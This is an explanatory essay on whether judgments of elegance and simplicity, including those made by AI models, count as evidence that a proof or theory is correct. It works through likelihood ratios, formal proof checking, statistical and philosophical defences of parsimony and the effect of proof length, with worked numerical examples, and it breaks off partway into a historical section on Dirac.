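# Can AI models' judgments of elegance and simplicity serve as evidence of correctness?

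## What would make a judgment of elegance evidence of correctness?

Mathematicians and scientists often take the elegance of an argument as a sign that it is right. Large language models now make the same kind of judgment when they grade proofs, review papers or rank research proposals. Whether a model calling an argument elegant should raise confidence in it depends on the model, the subject and where the arguments came from, and much of this can be measured.

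Suppose a student asks a model to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more, and the model writes two proofs. In the first, it uses calculus to find the turning points, works out the values there and at x = −1, and concludes that the lowest value is 0. In the second, it states in one line that the expression factors as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative in that range. The model adds that the one-line proof is more elegant, but nobody has checked either proof.

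The one-line proof is wrong because it puts the square on the wrong bracket, giving (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses it as an example of a bad proof of a true statement. The correct and incorrect versions use the same idea and look nearly identical, so a reader judging by elegance would probably rate them alike. Elegance could still be some evidence of correctness if, over many proofs, it appeared more often in correct ones than in incorrect ones.

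### Elegance and its neighbours

Elegance here means that an argument reaches its conclusion in few, well-chosen and unifying steps. The correct factoring is elegant, while the calculus proof is just as sound but less elegant. Surface polish means the formatting, fluent prose, dense notation or confident tone of the presentation, all of which can change while the argument stays the same. Typesetting the calculus proof nicely would make it more polished but no more elegant. A polished argument can also be nonsense. Klowden and Tao (2026) note in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that AI-generated mathematics can look flawless while asserting, for instance, that all odd numbers are prime.

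Simplicity is usually a property of theories. A theory has syntactic simplicity if its basic principles are few and short, and parsimony if it says that few things, or kinds of things, exist. The two can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers who supposed an unseen planet added an object to their account of what exists, but could then explain the wobbles of the known planets without complicating the laws of motion. The same entry uses "elegance" to mean syntactic simplicity, but this report does not. Scientists also use the words loosely, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* says that people often call simpler theories "beautiful" or "elegant".

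### What counts as correct

A proof is correct when every step follows from what came before. An incorrect proof can still have a true conclusion, as with the one-line proof, which fails even though the polynomial is non-negative. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a report on a model that writes and checks proofs, makes the same point about final answers, which a model can get right through flawed logic or lucky errors.

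Importance and interest are also separate from correctness. Klowden and Tao cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps. They also worry about a flood of AI-generated papers whose results are correct and new but add little to anyone's understanding. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that correctness is not what gives a proof its epistemic value, and that some incorrect attempts have been exceptionally valuable. Even someone who accepts that argument may need to know whether a particular proof is correct.

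In mathematics, formal verification can check a proof without relying on taste. A person or a model writes the statement and its proof in a computer language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of The Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Klowden and Tao show how a valid proof can be about the wrong statement. Fermat's last theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but if the formal version also allows zero, the computer will accept a proof that it is false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ.

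A formal check also doesn't show whether the written argument is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the faulty factoring proof and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT found the right factors itself and returned a valid Lean proof. The researchers found a less elementary mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. In such a case the theorem still holds, but someone has to check the written proof separately.

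The correctness of a formal proof also doesn't depend on its style or on whether it makes sense as a story. Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, consists of 175,187 machine-written files with no accompanying paper. A critic named Nielsen noticed that a condition meant to express something geometric was simply the constant "True", and concluded that the archive proved nothing. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the archive over 52 hours and confirmed that the condition was just "True", but rejected Nielsen's conclusion because an empty intermediate step does not invalidate a derivation that a sound kernel accepts.

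### The likelihood ratio

Evidence for a claim is something that one would expect to see more often if the claim were true than if it were false. The usual comparison is with a medical test. A test that comes back positive for half of the sick and half of the healthy is useless, however accurate the machine that runs it. The measure of its worth is the likelihood ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For elegance it is

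**likelihood ratio = share of correct arguments judged elegant ÷ share of wrong arguments judged elegant**

A ratio above 1 makes the judgment evidence of correctness, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence of error. At exactly 1 it is no evidence at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then tells the reader what to do with the ratio. In its odds form it reads

**odds after the judgment = odds before × likelihood ratio**

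where the odds are the chance that an argument is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. The odds before come from the base rate, the share of arguments in the collection that are correct before anyone judges their elegance.

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 proofs, of which 600 are correct. A judge calls half of the correct proofs and a quarter of the wrong ones elegant.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
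|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged elegant | 300 | 100 | 400 | 75% |
| Not judged elegant | 300 | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| All proofs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |

If 600 of 1,000 proofs are correct, and a judge calls half of the correct proofs and a quarter of the wrong ones elegant, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. This doubles the odds that a proof called elegant is correct from 1.5 to 3, raising the chance from 60% to 75%. For a proof not called elegant, the chance falls to 50%. The judgment is therefore informative, though a quarter of the elegant proofs are still wrong. If the judge also called half of the wrong proofs elegant, 300 of the 500 elegant proofs would be correct, and the chance would stay at 60%. The judge might still be sincere and consistent, but the verdicts would be unrelated to correctness.

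The base rate matters as much as the ratio. If only 100 of the 1,000 proofs were correct and the judge behaved as in the table, it would call 50 correct proofs and 225 wrong ones elegant, so an elegant proof would have an 18% chance of being right. The judgment would double the odds that the proof was correct, but the proof would still most likely be wrong. Confusing the strength of a new piece of evidence with the total evidence for a claim is called the base-rate fallacy.

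There is some dispute about how far the ratio can serve as a general measure of evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking held that data favour one hypothesis over another whenever the ratio exceeds 1, but later doubted that a given value means the same strength of evidence across applications. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts that this is a problem but argues that proper calibration can solve it. The arithmetic is safe for a collection with known counts, as in the table, but it doesn't justify applying a ratio of 2 from olympiad proofs to physics papers.

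### How a model comes to make the judgment

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, but also from books, code and academic papers (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The common measure of success at this stage is perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a text well.

Next, developers train the model on preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a procedure in which people rank the model's answers and developers use the rankings to build a reward model, which can score any answer. Further training adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher. An LLM judge, which is a large language model asked to score answers or choose between them, can also do the reward model's job. Shao and colleagues trained such a judge on experts' marks: 1 for a complete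 and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. They then used its scores to train a model that writes proofs.

That scale grades rigour. It is less clear what a model bases its answer on when someone asks about elegance instead. The model may have picked up some of a mathematician's feel for a sound argument from all those papers, or it may have learned what texts that people praise look like. We can't tell which from the training procedure, so we have to measure the likelihood ratio.

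### What moves the ratio

Whether a judgment of elegance is evidence of correctness depends largely on who is judging. Klowden and Tao describe a "smell" by which experienced mathematicians form a first impression of a proof well before they check the steps. Part of a good smell is a sense of insight, where the reader can see which parts of the proof handle the main difficulties and which are routine. This may track correctness because a misplaced sign is more likely to be repairable when a proof has a clear strategy for its main difficulties. But that is a reason to expect that some similar proof is correct, which is a weaker claim than that the proof as written is correct.

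Whether elegance is evidence of correctness also depends on the field. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, thought Occam's razor useful in physics but dangerous in biology, where he called it "very rash" to be guided by simplicity and elegance. The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that the force of an appeal to parsimony always depends on background assumptions about the subject. Others have offered general defences of simplicity, which the next section covers.

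How the arguments were produced may matter most for AI. The smell test worked reasonably well on human proofs because, Klowden and Tao suggest, authors with poor intuition also tended to leave superficial faults that alerted the reader. Developers build language models to produce text that resembles correct proofs as closely as possible, so a model's wrong proof need not have those faults. In the invented collection, this would raise the share of wrong proofs that pass for elegant from a quarter towards a half, and lower the ratio from 2 towards 1. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, adds that a human author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma signals where the hard step is, and that AI polishing may remove such signals.

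AI proofs may also differ in substance. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the results cited in AI-generated proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with those cited in human proofs. The citations from different AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones. This is a good reason not to assume that a ratio measured on human work carries over to AI proofs, although the finding is about style and does not show that elegance is weaker evidence of correctness in an AI proof.

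Elegance can stop helping a reader distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones if the proofs have already been selected for elegance. Suppose that a model passes on only the 400 elegant proofs from the table. The reader gets a better collection, with 75% of the proofs correct. But every proof in it is elegant, right or wrong, so the ratio within that collection is 1, and learning that a proof is elegant gives no further evidence that it is correct. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical case with a similar difficulty at a much higher base rate, in which an AI system writes 100 papers a day and 99 are entirely correct. Because all the papers come from one source, the usual cues for judging papers don't help identify the one that isn't. Training a model to please the judge can also change the counts, as a later section shows with the same 1,000 proofs.

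### A reliable model and an informative judgment

A model can usually be right without its judgments of elegance being evidence of correctness. Suppose that 99% of a model's proofs are correct, and that it calls half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones elegant. Its elegance judgment is worthless as evidence, because a proof it calls elegant still has a 99% chance of being correct. A much weaker model, with only 10% of its proofs correct, might call 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones elegant. Its correct proofs are then nine times as likely as its wrong ones to be called elegant, and the label raises a proof's probability of being correct from 10% to 50%. The first model's proofs are still preferable, because 99% of them are correct whether or not it calls them elegant.

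It also matters whether the judgment adds anything once a direct check is available. Roche and Sober, two philosophers, give a useful model for this in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, though their subject is explanation. Suppose we use the share of people with lung cancer who had been heavy smokers to estimate the chance that a particular patient was one. Learning that the smoking, if it happened, would explain the cancer does not change the estimate. In their terms, the observation "screens off" the explanatory fact: Pr(H | O and E) = Pr(H | O), where H is the hypothesis that the patient smoked heavily, O is the observation that the patient has lung cancer, and E is the fact that H, if true, would explain O.

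Checking the student's polynomial directly takes a few seconds. At x = 0, the original expression equals 1 and the supposed factoring equals −1, so the one-line proof fails, however elegant it seems. Before that check, praise for the proof's elegance could still have been evidence that it was correct. Roche and Sober grant the general point with an example about inherited traits. Once you know whether a parent has a trait, you learn nothing more about the grandchild from knowing that the grandparent has it, but you may learn a good deal if you don't know about the parent.

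Roche and Sober say that screening off is a poor test for purely logical facts, because standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows all of logic, so applying the test to proofs needs some care. Such a reasoner would give every proof a probability of 0 or 1 and have no use for elegance. The percentages here are for a reader with limited time, who treats a proof as one draw from a collection.

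Most real checks are incomplete, so elegance might still add evidence after a proof has passed one. Suppose a referee passes all 600 correct proofs in the invented collection, along with 80 of the 400 wrong ones. A proof that passes has an 88% chance of being correct. If the judge calls a quarter of those 80 elegant, and half of the correct proofs as before, then an elegant proof that has passed is 94% likely to be correct. If the judge calls half of the 80 elegant, the figure stays at 88%. The second outcome is quite possible even for a judge with a ratio of 2 over the whole collection, because the errors a referee misses may be the ones that leave an argument looking elegant. To find out which outcome holds, someone would have to collect elegance judgments on proofs that had passed the first check, and then put those proofs through a stricter one.

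## When is a simpler hypothesis more likely to be true?

Simple theories are easier to remember, use and test, but these practical advantages have no bearing on whether the theories are true. In *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, Sober (1998) treats the real puzzle as why a difference in simplicity should affect what anyone believes. Philosophers and statisticians have given several answers, but most concern hypotheses that can be tested against data, and little of the case for simplicity carries over to proofs.

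The least controversial answer is that a hypothesis is more likely to be true without unnecessary parts. Suppose one theory posits a new particle, and a rival posits the same particle plus an unrelated second one that doesn't help explain anything. If the first particle has an 80% chance of existing and the second has a 60% chance, the simpler theory has an 80% chance of being true and the rival has a 48% chance, because the rival needs both particles to exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the anti-superfluity principle. It only supports leaving the second particle out of the theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes this "razor of silence" from a "razor of denial", which asserts that the second particle doesn't exist. Denial would be a mistake in this example, because there is only a 32% chance that the first particle exists without the second.

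In most scientific disputes, the extra parts of the more complex theory do explain something, so anyone who defends simplicity has to show why a theory with fewer parts should be more probable.

### The cost of flexibility

One defence of simplicity starts from the fact that a flexible hypothesis can fit many different results. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times. The simple hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The flexible hypothesis is that its chance of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely before the tosses (a uniform prior).

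If the coin is fair, any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. For the flexible hypothesis, one averages over every possible chance of heads, p. For a sequence with h heads, the average is

**∫₀¹ pʰ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʰ dp = h!(10 − h)! ÷ 11!**

This comes to 1/2772 for a sequence with five heads and 1/110 for one with nine.

| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Which hypothesis the sequence favours |
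|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | Fair, 2.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 1/1024 | 1/2310 | Fair, 2.3 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | Fair, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | Unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | Unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/11 | Unknown bias, 93 to 1 |

The reason is easier to see in the total number of heads. With an unknown bias, all eleven totals from zero to ten are equally likely, at 9.1% each. With a fair coin, the probability of exactly five heads is 24.6%, and that of nine heads is only 1%. An even result supports the simple hypothesis because the flexible one spreads its probability evenly over all eleven totals. A lopsided result counts heavily against the simple hypothesis, and its simplicity doesn't make up for that.

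MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, splits the probability that a flexible hypothesis gives the data into two factors: how well its best version fits, and an "Occam factor", a number below 1 that penalises the hypothesis for the versions that would have fitted badly. For nine heads, the best version is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. It gives the sequence a probability of about 1/26, and an Occam factor of about 0.23 reduces this to 1/110. For five heads, the best version is the fair coin, so the flexible hypothesis is penalised without fitting any better.

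The penalty can be enormous. MacKay asks what rule produced the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people answer "add 4", but the numbers also fit a rule that replaces each number x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, which predicts −19.9 next. MacKay gives equal prior probabilities to "add some whole number" and "apply some cubic formula of this form". For the adding rule, the first number and the number to add could each be anything from −50 to 50. Only one pair gives the observed sequence, so the probability of getting that sequence is (1/101)², or about 1 in 10,000. The cubic needs three fractions as well as a first number, and the probability that they all have the right values is about 2.5 in a trillion. The adding rule is therefore about forty million times more probable than the cubic, given the data. MacKay admits that this figure depends on the ranges chosen for the numbers, but other reasonable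 choices would still penalise a rule with more free numbers.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that this argument is circular. Suppose that the coin's chance of heads must be a multiple of 10%, and that a statistician gives a probability of 50% to the fair coin and divides the other 50% equally among the ten biased ones. Each particular bias, such as a 60% chance of heads, then starts with a probability of 5%, a tenth of the probability of fairness, even though the statistician treated "fair" and "biased" equally. Kelly thinks this head start for the simple hypothesis needs a separate argument.

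In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) regards the likelihood argument as the most promising defence of simplicity and largely accepts the description. If we compare the broad hypotheses "the relationship is a straight line" and "the relationship is a parabola", the line predicts the data better. If we instead compare a particular line, such as y = 7 − 2x, with a particular parabola, such as y = 7 − 2x + x², both may fit almost perfectly. The line's advantage is then in its prior probability, since the parabola requires three numbers to take specified values and the line only two. Huemer's reply works when nothing marks out the particular values in advance, but it seems odd to apply it to a coin. The hypothesis that a coin is fair deserves a high prior probability because people have handled a lot of coins and most of them were close to fair. Few people would give "exactly fair"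 half of the probability if the coin were visibly bent.

### Simpler models and better predictions

Another reason to prefer simple models is that they are less prone to overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the data. Suppose a researcher fits a curve to some inaccurate measurements. The best parabola always fits at least as well as the best straight line, because a line is a parabola whose squared term is zero. But part of any improvement comes from matching errors in the measurements, and those errors won't recur in the next batch.

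In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved a theorem about how much to allow for it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober later used the theorem to explain why scientists are right to prefer simpler models in some circumstances. In their version,

**estimated predictive accuracy of M = (1/N) × [log-likelihood of L(M) − k]**

where M is a model such as "some straight line", L(M) is its best-fitting member, N is the number of data points and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting member gives the data, so a higher value means a closer fit. Someone who follows the Akaike information criterion (AIC) picks the model with the highest score.

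For the ten tosses, "fair" has no adjustable parameters and a log-likelihood of −6.9 whatever the sequence. With nine heads, "unknown bias" has a best fit of −3.3, which falls to −4.3 after the deduction for its one parameter but is still higher than the score for "fair". With five heads, its score after the deduction is −7.9, which is lower than the score for "fair". AIC switches to "unknown bias" between seven and eight heads, as the Bayesian comparison did.

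Under the Akaike information criterion (AIC), simplicity matters most in small samples. AIC favors adding a parameter only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. That threshold stays the same as the data grow, while the improvement from fitting a real bend in the curve increases.

A good AIC score is not evidence that a model is true. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time. An estimate from ten tosses will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, while assuming the coin is fair gives an error of only one point. Someone betting on future tosses should therefore use the fair-coin model, even though it is false and the model that leaves the bias open is true. Forster and Sober accept this consequence. They hold that simplicity in curve-fitting is a guide to predictive accuracy, and only when the data contain error.

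Other criteria penalize extra parameters by different amounts. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, deducts half the logarithm of the sample size for each parameter, which is 2.3 for 100 data points. At that sample size, adding a parameter that raised the log-likelihood by 2 would improve a model's score under AIC but worsen it under BIC. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forster and Sober see no conflict, because AIC may be better for predictive accuracy and BIC for probable truth. Many statisticians think the conflict is real and that research can settle which criterion works best over the widest range of problems. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy's *Bayes Not Bust* defends the Bayesian approach against Forster's objections and compares AIC with a rival method based on message length.

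Researchers can also control overfitting while keeping a complicated model. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) points out that parsimony is particularly relevant when researchers fit models by optimisation, as in least squares. In a hierarchical model, the researcher treats the parameters as draws from a common distribution. The estimate for a small school, for example, moves towards the average for all schools, so the model can have hundreds of parameters without fitting noise. Gelman calls Occam's razor "more of a slogan than a hypothesis", and is more interested in whether it is useful.

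### Shorter descriptions

Counting parameters works for coins and curves, but many hypotheses have no parameters to count. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed that simpler equations should have higher prior probabilities. Jeffreys's later rule was to write a law as a differential equation and assign it a prior of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients.

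The philosopher Karl Popper argued that simpler laws cannot always be more probable. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so if the planets move in circles, they also move in ellipses, and the circle hypothesis cannot be more probable than the ellipse hypothesis. The usual answer is to compare circles with ellipses that aren't circles. The circle hypothesis can then be given a higher probability, but logic doesn't require it.

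Ray Solomonoff extended the idea in the 1960s to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Its description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that does so, and its weight is

**weight of h = 2^(−length of h)**

Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so one that takes 20 more bits than its rival starts out about a million times less probable. The same halving occurs if we write a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, since any given program of n bits then has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. If no complete program is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to no more than 1.

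Bayes' rule then accounts for the data. A result with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to encode, so the best hypothesis minimizes the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to encode the data under it. In the coin example, a sequence with five heads takes 10 bits to encode under "fair" and 11.4 under "unknown bias". A sequence with nine heads takes 10 and 6.8 bits, so "unknown bias" is better in that case if it takes less than 3.2 extra bits to state.

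Huemer discusses two arguments for why longer hypotheses should be less probable. One is that complexity has a minimum but no maximum. If the true theory can have complexity 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, the probabilities must eventually shrink towards zero, because they have to add up to 1. This argument doesn't show that the simplest theories are more probable than slightly more complex ones, since the probability could rise from complexity 1 to complexity 50 and fall only after that.

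The other argument is that there are more complex theories than simple ones. Suppose ten simple theories share a 30% probability and a thousand complex ones share the other 70%. Each simple theory then has a 3% chance and each complex one, on average, has 0.07%. So a person can consider any given simple theory more likely than any given complex one and still think the truth is probably complex. Program length fits this argument well, since every extra bit doubles the number of possible strings.

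The obvious worry about description length is that it depends on the language. A mathematical result called the invariance theorem partly answers this. For any two universal programming languages A and B, meaning languages that can express any computation, there is a constant c such that

**|length of h in A − length of h in B| ≤ c**

for every hypothesis h. The constant exists because a program in A can begin with a translator for B, and the translator has the same length whatever comes after it. If c is 1,000 bits, the choice of language makes little difference to a description of a billion bits.

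But it can change which of two short hypotheses is simpler. The theorem allows hypotheses of 50 and 60 bits in A to swap places in B. A dishonest programmer could even design a language to favour a particular hypothesis. Starting with any universal language, they could use the single bit 0 to mean "my favourite hypothesis" and put a 1 in front of every other program. The new language would still be universal, and everything else in it would be only one bit longer than before, but the favourite would have a weight of at least one half. The hypotheses that people argue over, in words or in a few lines of equations, may well be short enough for this to matter.

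Defenders can reply that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run. If some computable rule generates the data, the expected total squared error of Solomonoff's predictions stays below a limit proportional to the rule's description length, even if the data never end. A bad choice of language raises the limit but doesn't remove it. This is less reassuring to someone who has little data and has to choose now. Also, no algorithm can find the shortest description in every case, so in practice people use approximations or judge by eye.

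### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly defends simplicity without claiming that simple theories are more probable. He compares strategies for inquiry by how often someone following them may have to retract a belief before reaching the truth.

The basic example comes from Oliver Schulte. Physicists are looking for a particle they have never detected. If it exists, their instruments will eventually find it, but nobody knows when. One physicist denies that the particle exists until someone detects it, and so changes position at most once. A colleague believes in the particle until 10,000 searches have failed and then denies it. If search 10,001 succeeds, the colleague changes position a second time. Both eventually reach the truth, but the physicist who followed Occam's razor changes position fewer times in the worst case.

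This argument does not assume that the world is simple, and it uses no prior probabilities. It guarantees at most one change of mind whether particles of this kind are rare or common, so it gives no probability that the particle doesn't exist and can't help someone decide whether to bet on the simple theory today.

The argument also assumes that one detection proves the particle exists, but that repeated failures to detect it never prove that it doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument is harder to apply when detectors make mistakes in both directions, and that Kelly had not yet extended it to statistical hypotheses, which no single observation refutes. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick asks why someone predicting the next experiment should care about reaching the truth in the long run. Kelly and two colleagues continued the debate in 2016.

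### Does simplicity count everywhere?

Richard Swinburne makes the boldest claim, that simplicity counts in favour of a theory's truth as a matter of "ultimate a priori epistemic principle". He argues that scientists' methods for choosing theories plainly work, and that preferring simple theories is one of those methods. On his view, no experiment could establish the principle and nothing more basic supports it, so we have to accept it as it stands. But it is unclear how to persuade someone who doesn't find the principle obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it can be hard to tell an a priori defence of simplicity from no defence at all.

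Huemer considers a version that rests instead on the success of science. This version is circular if we credit the methods of science with its success because that is the simplest explanation. Counting successes also gives only half of a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out the simple theories that failed, and there may be many of them. A section below covers the historical record of beautiful theories.

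The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, count against any general principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They show that if every possible rule linking inputs to outputs is equally likely, all methods of learning from examples do equally well, on average, on cases they haven't seen. For example, of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses, four begin with eight heads, and two of those four have heads on the ninth toss. If all the sequences are equally likely, someone who sees eight heads and predicts a ninth will be right half the time, as will someone who predicts tails.

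The usual reply is that nobody should treat every possible rule as equally likely. Nearly all long sequences have no pattern to find. Fewer than one in 1,000 have a description more than ten bits shorter than themselves, so giving every sequence equal weight means being almost certain that the past is no guide to the future. In the coin example, equal weights are the same as assuming that the coin is fair. Eight heads in a row favour "unknown bias" over a fair coin by 28 to 1. Someone who had given both hypotheses some probability would now expect another head, but someone who had been certain that the coin was fair would still put the chance of a head at one half after any run of tosses.

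This keeps learning possible, but it means that a preference for simplicity doesn't work whatever the world is like. The preference has to come from an assumption about which patterns are common. In machine learning, it is therefore an empirical question whether the patterns that trained networks compress easily are also common in the world. A later section returns to this question.

In *When is the simpler theory better?*, Sober argues that simplicity can bear on what the world is like in two settings, when comparing likelihoods and when selecting models. Outside them, an appeal to simplicity may stand in for a background belief. For example, some biologists reject the claim that a trait evolved because it benefited a whole group, since benefits to individuals explain it more parsimoniously. Sober replies that they are relying on a belief that the conditions for group selection are rare.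 If that belief is right, it supports their conclusion without parsimony, and if it is wrong, parsimony won't help. John Norton's *Model Selection* likewise treats simplicity as a surrogate for background facts and rejects any universal principle of parsimony. Kelly replies that scientists typically turn to simplicity when their background knowledge has failed to settle the matter.

Huemer gives an example that supports Sober. Suppose you are at home when your lamp and your computer go off at the same moment. A power failure is a better explanation than a dead bulb and a separate computer crash, because it predicts that both would stop at once. Now suppose you left them on, went away for six months and came back to find both off. The power failure is still the simpler explanation, since it needs one cause instead of two. But it would have to have happened within a few hours of your return,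 while the bulb and the computer had six months in which to fail, so the two separate failures are now more probable. Huemer adds that once the probabilities are clear, the power failure's simplicity doesn't count in its favor at all.

A preference for fewer things needs similar limits. In the 1930s, physicists found that some spin was missing after a kind of radioactive decay. They supposed that each decay released one unseen particle, the neutrino, with a spin of 1/2. Two particles with a spin of 1/4, or ten with a spin of 1/20, would also have accounted for the missing spin. Jansson and Tallant, in *Quantitative Parsimony*, argue that there is a probabilistic reason to prefer one particle, as there was to posit one planet beyond Uranus instead of several. Several planets could produce the effects of one only if they moved in certain restricted ways, which is unlikely in advance. But Jansson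 and Tallant reject a general rule of minimising the number of things in the universe. If the universe were going to collapse, such a rule would favour an early collapse, because fewer neutrinos would have time to form.

Huemer thinks appeals to parsimony in philosophy typically have no evidential value. Physicalists hold that mental states are nothing over and above physical states, and some of them argue that their view is more probable than dualism because it needs fewer kinds of thing. But if brain scans show that pain goes with some pattern of activity, a dualist can posit a law connecting the two, and a physicalist can say that the pain depends on the activity for its existence. Either view can accommodate any correlation that scientists find, so physicalism doesn't make riskier predictions and the likelihood argument doesn't favor it. The argument about endless degrees of complexity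 doesn't help either, because the debate is about how mind and matter are related and has only a handful of possible answers. Huemer draws the same conclusion about the dispute over whether properties such as redness exist in addition to red things. He allows that someone could still find another justification for parsimony that works in philosophy, but the burden is on those who appeal to it.

### From hypotheses to proofs

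These arguments apply directly, under the same conditions, to the many papers and research proposals that contain hypotheses about the world. Readers should be more wary of an empirical paper with a flexible model and a small sample than of one with a rigid model that fits equally well. Removing an unnecessary premise from a paper or proposal's argument also leaves fewer ways for the argument to be wrong.

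A proof's length does not determine whether it is valid. A proof is not fitted to noisy data, so it cannot overfit, and a short proof makes no riskier prediction than a long one. A valid proof stays valid if someone adds ten correct but unnecessary steps, but cutting a necessary step to make it neater makes it invalid. If simplicity is evidence that a proof is correct, it can only be because a simpler proof has fewer places for an error or is easier to check.

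For the number of places, suppose that a proof has n steps, that each has the same chance e of being wrong, and that errors occur independently. Then

**chance that the whole proof is correct = (1 − e)ⁿ**

| Steps | 1% chance of error per step | 5% chance of error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

Brevity could then be strong evidence of correctness. Suppose a collection contains 500 ten-step proofs and 500 hundred-step proofs, and each step has a 1% chance of error. About 452 of the short proofs and 183 of the long ones will be correct. A judge who called all the short proofs elegant and none of the long ones would apply the word to 71% of the correct proofs and 13% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 5.

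The weakest assumption here is that steps are equally risky. Authors often shorten a proof by putting more into each step. In the table, a ten-step proof with a 5% risk of error per step has almost the same chance of being correct as a fifty-step proof with a 1% risk. If the risk in the shorter proof were 10% per step, its chance would fall to 35%, and the longer proof would be much safer. The student's one-line factoring was about as short as a proof can be, but its only step was wrong.

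There is also no neutral way to count the steps in a proof. Citing Fermat's last theorem is one step for a reader who accepts the theorem, but an enormous number for a reader who wants to see its full proof. This is the language problem again, because translating two arguments from one style of proof to another can change which is shorter.

Errors aren't independent, because an author who misunderstands a definition may make the same mistake in every step that uses it. In the extreme case, the only possible error is a single misunderstanding with a 1% chance of occurring, and a proof of any length has a 99% chance of being correct. The formula also treats all errors alike. A false remark that the conclusion doesn't depend on makes the proof incorrect as written, but an editor can delete it.

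It also matters which proofs come to a reader's attention. If specialists have spent decades on a problem, they have probably tried the short approaches, so a two-page solution from a stranger deserves more suspicion than its length alone would suggest. If a sound proof checker has verified every step, e is zero and the formula gives 100% for any n, so the proof's length doesn't count against it.

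Ease of checking, by contrast, makes a short proof more likely to be correct only if someone has checked it. Suppose that there are 1,000 short proofs and 1,000 long ones, and that 600 of each are correct, so length is initially no evidence of correctness. A referee accepts all the correct proofs and rejects 360 of the 400 wrong short ones. With less time for each step of the long proofs, the referee rejects only 200 of the 400 wrong ones. An accepted short proof is then 94% likely to be correct, and an accepted long one 75%. Authors can produce the same effect by checking their own drafts before submitting them. If nobody has checked the proofs, the short ones are still only 60% likely to be correct.

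## Has beauty led scientists to true theories?

Some physicists have trusted beauty more than experiments. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1963 that "beauty in one's equations" matters more than agreement with experiment. His explanation was that someone who works for beauty, and has sound insight, is on "a sure line of progress" (both quoted in McAllister 1989, *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason*).

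Dirac's example was Erwin Schrödinger, whose first equation for the electron obeyed special relativity but gave the wrong results for hydrogen. Schrödinger put it aside and published an approximation that left out relativity. Dirac thought Schrödinger should have trusted the first equation, because the mismatch came from the electron's spin, which the equation didn't include. But the experiments had correctly shown that the equation was missing something, and physicists later found that it describes particles without spin.

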